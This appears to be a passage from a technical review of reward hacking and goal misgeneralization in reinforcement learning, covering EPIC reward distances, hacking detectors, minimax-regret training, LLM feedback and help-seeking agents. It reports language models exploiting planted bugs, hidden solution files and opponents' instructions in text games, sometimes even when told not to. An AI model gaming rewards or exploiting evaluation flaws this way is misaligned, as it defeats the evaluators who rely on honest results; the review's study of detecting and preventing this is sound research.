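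3. They calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the adjusted rewards over the chosen transitions. The distance is $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The adjustment in step 2 is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random. The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in scale, by a constant or by potential-based shaping. It is 1 if they are perfectly opposed.

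In the example with three states, let the true reward for entering A, B and C be 2, 1 and 0, and the learned reward 2, 0 and 1. If all transitions are equally common, step 2 subtracts the average of 1, leaving $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$. Their correlation is 0.5, so the EPIC distance is also 0.5, even though an agent that can reach A behaves identically under both rewards.

To see how the adjustment removes shaping, give A a potential of 3 and the other states 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving from B to A now earns $2 + 2.7 = 4.7$. The average reward for a random next move is −1.1 from A, 1.9 from B and 0.9 overall. The adjusted reward is therefore

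$$4.7 + 0.9(-1.1) - 1.9 - 0.9(0.9) = 1,$$

the same as without the bonus.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. For a true reward $R$ and a learned reward $\hat{R}$, the best policy for $\hat{R}$ loses at most

$$\frac{16K\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R,\hat{R})$$

of true return. Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward, and $K$ is large if the best policies often make transitions that are rare in the evaluators' set. The guarantee can cover new environments, but it is very loose. In the example, the typical size is about 1.3, so even with $K$ at its minimum of 1 the limit is about 103. The returns themselves can only lie between 0 and 20, so the theorem guarantees nothing here.

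A large distance does not prove harm, either. If the next state never depends on the agent's action, every policy earns the same return and the choice of reward doesn't matter. The theorem also concerns the best policy for each reward, not the policy that training finds. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on the correct reward, so the distance was zero, but the agents still ran past the coin.

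Step 2 causes a further problem for rewards computed from images. It combines states at random, so some pairs could never occur in sequence, such as two frames between which a cup jumps across the room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards are inaccurate on such pairs because they fall outside the training distribution, and it proposes a comparison that accounts for how the environment changes. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) considers the related case in which evaluators have data on only a few of the possible transitions.

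EPIC normally requires the true reward, which designers of real robots rarely have. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing a learned reward with a carefully built stand-in. If the stand-in is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, the learned reward's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the stand-in plus $\epsilon$. They also suggest grouping reward models that agree, because a larger group is more likely to be right. Grouping is risky because models can share a fault. For example, training with either RoboReward or Robometer made the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

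### Detecting odd behaviour

Pan and colleagues found that the true reward could fall suddenly as networks grew, and asked whether evaluators could detect the fall without measuring that reward. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, provides a trusted policy that people have checked, usually from a small or medium-sized network. A detector must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

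The detectors run the unknown policy and compare its action probabilities at regular intervals with those the trusted policy would have had in the same situation. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance. For a choice among separate actions with probabilities $p_a$ and $q_a$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(\sqrt{p_a} - \sqrt{q_a}\big)^2.$$

Suppose the trusted policy would tighten COVID-19 restrictions with probability 0.1, keep them with probability 0.8 and relax them with probability 0.1. If the unknown policy assigns these actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance between the two policies is about 0.33. A detector can average these distances over a run or take their range, the largest minus the smallest. If the policies differ this much on 10 of 200 days and agree on the rest, the average is 0.017 and the range is 0.33.

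The table gives each detector's AUROC for ranking problematic policies as more suspicious than acceptable ones. Jensen–Shannon divergence is another standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
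| Merging traffic, area too small | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would give 50%. The range may work well for COVID-19 because the harmful policy differs mainly in imposing restrictions too early. But evaluators would have to know what kind of fault to expect to choose the right detector.

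The samples are also small. With seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, there are only 21 pairs to rank, so ranking one pair differently changes the AUROC by almost five percentage points. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) and recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). On the first task, all three detectors score 0.824. Flagging every policy would give the same score, because precision would be 0.7 and recall would be 1.

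A detector of this kind measures how much a policy differs from the trusted policy, so it can flag an improvement and miss an exploit that changes actions only slightly. Pan and colleagues tested it on the traffic and pandemic simulators, neither of which uses images.

### A larger study, with weaker foundations

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report much broader tests in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, later retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. They analysed 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, including five Atari games and four robot simulations in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Their six detectors check for signs such as impossible scores, sudden jumps in reward and unusual sequences of three actions. Together, the detectors reached 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall.

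These figures are less useful than they look. Two of the six detectors compare the proxy with the true reward, so the full system cannot run without the true reward. Experts labelled only 2,156 episodes, and Shihab and colleagues used those same episodes both to choose the detectors' thresholds and to report accuracy. They did this with cross-validation, which separates tuning data from test data in each round. They counted each of the other 13,091 episodes as reward hacking if at least three detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular and exclude those episodes from the accuracy figures, but the circularity also means that the larger sample cannot show how common reward hacking is.

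The precision would also be lower where hacking is rarer. If 20% of the labelled episodes involved hacking, an illustrative figure, the reported accuracy would imply false alarms in about 5.6% of normal episodes. If the same detectors were used where hacking occurred in 1% of episodes, they would catch about 8 of the 10 cases in every 1,000 episodes and raise about 56 false alarms, for a precision of 13%.

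The study has few episodes for so many environments. If all five algorithms had run in every environment with ten random seeds, each training run would have about 20 episodes, whereas agents often train for many thousands. Its list of warning signs is useful, but the study is weak evidence that the detectors would work on a new agent trained from pixels.

### Planting the exploits

Evaluators can avoid arguments over what counts as hacking by putting the exploits into the environment themselves. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this for language models playing text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They added a simulated file system containing, for example, a hidden solution file or buggy source code. In two-player games, a model could also find its opponent's instructions or a file that let it insert text into what the opponent read. A program recorded every use of these exploits,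 so nobody had to interpret the run.

One study tested 12 language models on 21 games, with five runs of three consecutive games for each. On average, the models used a planted exploit in 17.2% of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%. They exploited bugs most often (34.8%) and rarely inserted text into the opponent's instructions (3.8%). In separate tests on three games, most models hacked more often as the task became harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced their frequency but did not eliminate them.

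Roth and colleagues also report how often a model wins when it does not hack. Models hack more on difficult tasks, so the games left in this calculation are easier on average, and the honest win rate may look better than it should. A weakness of the hack rate is that it counts opening the hidden solution file as a hack even if the model never uses the answer.

The method measures only the exploits the designers planted, so it would have missed the blinking platforms in Q*bert, which nobody knew about. A designer could plant a similar bug in a pixel game and have the simulator record each use. However, Roth and colleagues' environments are all text games, and they tested models that were already trained instead of training new agents in those games.

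### When is a failure catastrophic?

None of these measures sets a threshold for serious harm. Regret does not supply one, because an agent that falls short of the best possible return may still have done some good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* proposes two other reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the expected return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

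$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

At $\eta = 0$, the outcome is no better than it would have been without the agent. At $\eta = 1$, the agent has undone all the benefit of past and ongoing human effort.

The paper's example is a grid of 48 × 48 cells with one desirable and one undesirable location. People have already moved the state close to the desirable location and keep improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting state and 3.7 from later improvements. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that earns 8 is beneficial, even if it could have earned more. An agent that earns 3.9 has destroyed half the baseline value, so $\eta = 0.5$.

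The paper makes "nothing to do with what people want" precise by taking the sequences that are independent of the designers' preferences and using the one with the shortest description in a programming language. In Minecraft, for example, a very short program can fill the world with random blocks or with air. Either would wipe out a city that players had built, but neither would create the city they most detest. The orthogonal value is therefore very bad but not the worst possible, which suits an agent that is indifferent to people rather than malicious.

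The argument about Minecraft is informal. The shortest description depends on the programming language. According to the paper, one could invent a language in which the best possible city has the shortest description, but common languages should give similar results. No general procedure exists for finding the shortest program, so evaluators would also have to estimate the orthogonal value.

The definition is of little use for most of the failures in video games. If nobody runs the CoinRun agent, nobody collects the coin, so an agent that misses it does no worse than the baseline. The definition is more relevant to a robot in a room that people have already arranged to their liking. Even there, it applies to the average over everything the designers are uncertain about, including their own preferences, and evaluators could not calculate that average from one agent's recorded runs.

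### What each measure needs

The measures require different information, and most of them leave the choice of a goal, exploit or standard to the evaluator.

| Measure | True reward | Altered levels | Trajectories | Network access | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden performance score | Yes, or human labels | No | Yes | No | Harm that the score omits or the tests never provoke |
| Score on altered levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Cues nobody thought to change, and the cause of a drop |
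| Agents and devices | To judge whether the goal is wrong | Yes | Yes | No | Goals missing from the list |
| EPIC distance | Yes, or a close stand-in | No | Sampled transitions | Only to query a learned reward | What the policy has learned |
| Comparison with a trusted policy | No | No | Yes | Action probabilities | Exploits that look like trusted behaviour |
| Shihab and colleagues' detectors | For two of the six | No | Yes | No | Hacking that resembles normal episodes |
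| Planted exploits | No | Yes, with exploits added | Yes | No | Exploits nobody planted |
| Catastrophic performance | Yes | No | Yes, with and without the agent | No | Failures that leave things no worse than before |

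## Can different training environments prevent the wrong goal?

Levels where the intended goal and a proxy require different behaviour can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, and training on such levels can help prevent this. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, but the researchers already knew which feature to vary. Developers who don't know this need a method that finds such levels for them, or another source of information about the intended goal.

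The standard way to vary training environments is domain randomisation. Designers choose which features of the environment may change, such as the layout of the walls or the position of an object, and a program draws each training level at random from a fixed distribution. They then train the policy to maximise average return, an objective known as maximum expected value.

### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

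Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective can allow a policy to pursue the wrong goal. In their setting, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing, meaning that a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose more than a margin $C$ of true return on them. It loses nothing on the other levels. After training, the share of distinguishing levels rises to $\beta$.

Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The first theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy $\pi$ is acceptable in training,

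$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon,$$

but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and fails at the true goal:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, it loses at most 0.01, and training that stops within 1% of the optimum may end with this policy. If every deployment level is distinguishing with a margin of 0.9, the same policy loses more than 0.9 in deployment.

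The theorem establishes only that such a policy is acceptable, not that training will find it.

### Training against the worst level

The alternative is to judge a policy by its regret, here measured separately on each level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

For a distribution of levels $\Lambda$, the expected regret $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average over its levels. Minimax expected regret asks for the policy with the lowest expected regret on the distribution that is worst for it:

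$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

An adversary could search for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance, while the agent learns to do better on them.

Suppose a mouse in a maze can earn a reward of at most 0.90 on any level by reaching the cheese. The cheese is in the corner on 99% of training levels and elsewhere on 1%. One policy goes straight to the corner, and another goes to the cheese wherever it is but takes a slightly longer route than necessary.

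| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Training average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 0.90 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.90 |
| Go to the cheese, less efficiently | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.880 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training favours the first policy, but minimax regret strongly favours the second. The second policy would have the better average only if the cheese were elsewhere on more than about 2.2% of levels.

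The second theorem states that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

for any deployment distribution over the same set of possible levels. The proof is short. If the agent can observe the whole level, an ideal policy has no regret anywhere, so the minimax optimum is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has an expected regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution, including the one it meets in deployment. If the adversary finds distributions only within $\eta$ of the worst, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

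Although both theorems use the same $\varepsilon$, the minimax regret condition is much harder to meet. For example, it is harder to come within 1% of the best return on every level than within 1% of the best average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy meets the minimax condition if and only if it is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every possible distribution. The minimax theorem therefore identifies the right target for training but does not establish whether training can reach it.

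The guarantee also becomes weaker when the agent observes only part of the level, as it often does with a camera. For example, two levels might look identical but have the reward behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The best the agent can do is choose at random, which gives a regret of 0.5 on each level. Once its regret on every other level has fallen to 0.5, the minimax objective does not reward further improvement, even on levels where the agent could see the right answer. The theorem then guarantees only that its deployment return is within $\varepsilon + 0.5$ of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined objective that continues to reduce regret on the remaining levels could correct this.

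A simpler adversary would choose the levels on which the agent scores lowest, whether or not a higher score was possible. This fails in the cheese maze because walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the agent cannot score lower than it does on these impossible levels. In most of the settings Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, about 80% of the levels this adversary kept were impossible, compared with 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents did not learn to perform well on any kind of level. A regret-based adversary discards impossible levels because they have zero regret.

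### Three mazes and two adversaries

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with PPO in three kinds of maze, each 13 × 13 cells. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and evaluated the agents on distinguishing levels. The table gives the approximate share that domain randomisation needed to produce the intended behaviour.

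| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still scored well on the usual levels, but on distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use. They were therefore pursuing a wrong goal and had not simply lost their abilities.

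The researchers compared randomisation with two methods that approximate minimax regret. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution, runs the agent on them without training it, and stores those with the highest estimated regret. In other rounds it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. PLR can repeat a useful level many times, but only after drawing it by chance.

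After training on some stored levels, ACCEL also copies them, makes 12 small random edits to each copy (such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point), and stores the copies that produce high regret. In the main experiments, these edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but ACCEL could make many variants of a distinguishing level once it had found one.

Both methods usually worked with fewer distinguishing levels than randomisation needed. In the corner maze, every version produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas randomisation needed 10%. The strongest version, ACCEL with exact knowledge of each level's best return, was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000.

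Longer training with randomisation was a poor substitute for the adversarial methods. In the dish maze, randomisation gradually began to work at a share of 0.1% when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. Even after 1.5 billion steps, it had not matched what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million. The adversarial methods took up to twice as long for the same number of training steps, because they also have to run the agent on levels it doesn't train on, but this extra time is small compared with the difference in results.

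The exact percentages probably don't carry over to other environments. The agents received the maze as a grid with separate channels, or layers of ones and zeros, for each kind of object. To get a clear case of the wrong goal in the dish maze, the researchers gave the dish six identical channels and the cheese one. When they gave the dish only one, all the methods, including randomisation, were somewhat robust even with few distinguishing levels. The amount of variation an agent needs therefore depends on how prominent the proxy is in its observations. In an image, a small coin might similarly be less prominent than a high wall beside it, but the agent would also have to learn to recognise both objects from pixels.

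A good average can also hide faults. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze layout and placed the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some agents that found it almost everywhere still missed it in individual positions.

### An adversary that misjudges regret

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return on a level. In the small mazes, a program could find it by searching for the shortest path. Even in the keys-and-chests maze, the program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects on each level. For most games and nearly all robot tasks, no such program exists.

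PLR and ACCEL therefore also ran with a computable estimate: the agent's highest return so far on the level minus its current average return. This estimate works if the agent sometimes succeeds by luck. But in the keys-and-chests maze, the distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, and an agent collecting keys rarely opened the chests quickly by chance.

In a hypothetical example, the best possible return on a distinguishing level is 2.7, but the agent has never earned more than 1.5 there and now averages 1.4. Its true regret is 1.3, but its estimated regret is 0.1. On an ordinary level, the agent averages 2.4 but once earned 2.9 in a lucky run, so its estimated regret is 0.5. The adversary therefore selects the ordinary level, and the agent gets less practice on the distinguishing level, where it needs practice most.

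With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than plain randomisation in the keys-and-chests maze. Errors in the estimate also affected ACCEL more than PLR, apparently because ACCEL spread its mistakes by copying and editing levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues are hopeful that minimax training will improve as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding or building rare levels that expose a wrong goal. The keys-and-chests result is a reason for caution, because a more flexible adversary helps only if it can also estimate what the agent could have achieved. This is hardest on levels where the agent has never pursued the right goal.

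### What the adversary must be able to change

With this method, developers do not need to know the proxy goal or pick out the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, but the adversary must be able to produce such levels. In the original CoinRun, the generator always puts the coin at the end. An agent that only runs right therefore incurs no regret from ignoring the coin on any of these levels, so the adversary cannot find one that separates the two goals.

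This limit also appeared in the experiments. When none of the training levels were distinguishing, PLR and the main version of ACCEL could not create any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL's edits move the cheese to any position, or change the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented the failure even when the original distribution contained none. The designers no longer had to decide how often the cheese should move, but they still had to make its position editable.

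Wide variation is easier to produce in a simulator than in a laboratory. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mention learned world models as a source of levels. But a world model trained only on recordings with the coin at the end of the level might not correctly depict a coin elsewhere, so it could omit the levels the adversary needs.

The reward must also be correct on the distinguishing levels. These levels are unusual by definition, and designers may have checked the reward least on them. In the drawer experiments, the reward model Robometer gave runs that opened the wrong drawer almost the same average score as successful runs. Under that reward, a policy that opened the wrong drawer would have had little regret, so an adversary would seldom have chosen the levels that exposed its mistake.

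False positives could cause a different problem, because the practical estimate of regret uses the highest return ever recorded on a level. If a vision-language model once marked a failed attempt at an impossible task as a success, that level would seem to have high regret from then on, and the agent would keep practising it. Minimax regret therefore addresses wrong goals learned from a correct reward, but it may make matters worse when the reward is faulty.

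### Feedback from a language model

Another remedy is to give the agent information missing from its reward. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to supervise an agent in the Procgen maze. During training, the cheese was always in a region around the top right corner, and they varied the region's size.

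The researchers trained the agent for 50 million steps and gave GPT-4 text versions of 300 of its runs. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese could not be distinguished from its location as the agent's goal. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, and GPT-4 compared pairs of these runs. It tended to choose whichever run came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then trained the agent for another 25 million steps in the original mazes, using the model's scores as the reward.

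This method did better than ordinary training for seven sizes of the region and about the same for three. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. A penalty for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere can affect training only if some levels put the cheese elsewhere, so the method also depends on having such levels. It seems to strengthen their influence, much as an adversary does by repeating them.

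GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, all of which needed three moves or fewer. But when given a route, it correctly judged 77% of the time whether the route reached the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory argue that a supervisor may therefore be useful without being able to do the task. This is encouraging, although half the routes reached the cheese, so guessing would have been right half the time. A judge working from camera images would also face the problems of vision-language models.

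GPT-4's diagnosis is also less impressive than the 80% figure suggests. In the researchers' example answer, GPT-4 lists a change in the cheese's location as one of eight possible problems, along with moving walls, larger mazes and fake cheeses. The researchers acted on the one that earlier work had already shown to matter. A developer without that knowledge would have had to try all eight.

The method is most useful when developers can run the agent on altered levels but have no reward there. If they can calculate the reward on those levels, training on them is simpler.

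### Describing the goal in words

Designers could also describe the task to the agent in natural language. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2023 master's thesis by Giulio Starace that investigates this approach. A reward of 1 at the end of the corridor fits both "reach the coin" and "go right", but the instruction "reach the coin" rules out "go right" for anyone who understands it.

An instruction that states the goal helps only if the agent learns what it means. If every training episode pairs "reach the coin" with a coin on the right, a network that starts with no knowledge of language can learn that the sentence means "go right". Training on other instructions could separate the two meanings, for instance if the agent must sometimes reach a different object at the right-hand end while the coin is elsewhere. A network that has already learned from text and images might associate the word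 "coin" with coins from the start, but even this may not be enough. The robot policy π0 is built on such a network, yet it learned to choose its task from the camera position and ignored the instruction.

### Asking for help

If developers cannot anticipate the change, the agent might still notice that something is unfamiliar and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun with agents that received images. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

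Some versions asked when the agent was unsure which action to take. For example, an agent might ask when its preferred action had a lower probability than on 80% of the steps in ordinary levels. Other versions used an anomaly detector, a network that learns what ordinary observations look like and scores how much a new one differs. The detector examined either the raw image or the signals in the next-to-last layer of the agent's own network.

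Every version that could ask for help collected the coin more often than an agent without help. But the versions based on uncertainty asked mostly at the wall at the end of the level, after passing the coin, and seldom when the coin appeared in an unusual place. They were therefore responding to the consequence of the mistake rather than the change that caused it.

A control that asked for the expert's help at random, regardless of what was on the screen, did significantly better than the uncertainty-based versions and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests bring in the expert earlier in the level. An agent that asks on 10% of steps has about a 65% chance of asking at least once in any ten steps, including those near the coin. The benefit in these experiments therefore came largely from the expert's skill and very little from the agent's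 ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation.

To measure how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained separate networks on the altered levels to decide when to ask. These did far better than any other version, and better than the expert playing alone. The network that received the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal signals asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), and mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

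Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all, which goes somewhat further than their evidence about the next-to-last layer. Hilton and colleagues found features that respond to coins in a middle layer of another CoinRun agent, so a network may detect the coin early on and discard the information before choosing an action. Either way, a request for help based on the agent's final signals cannot depend on information those signals omit. Using the raw image should avoid this problem, but the anomaly detector that used it barely outperformed the versions based on uncertainty, possibly because the coin covers few pixels compared with the background and the monsters.
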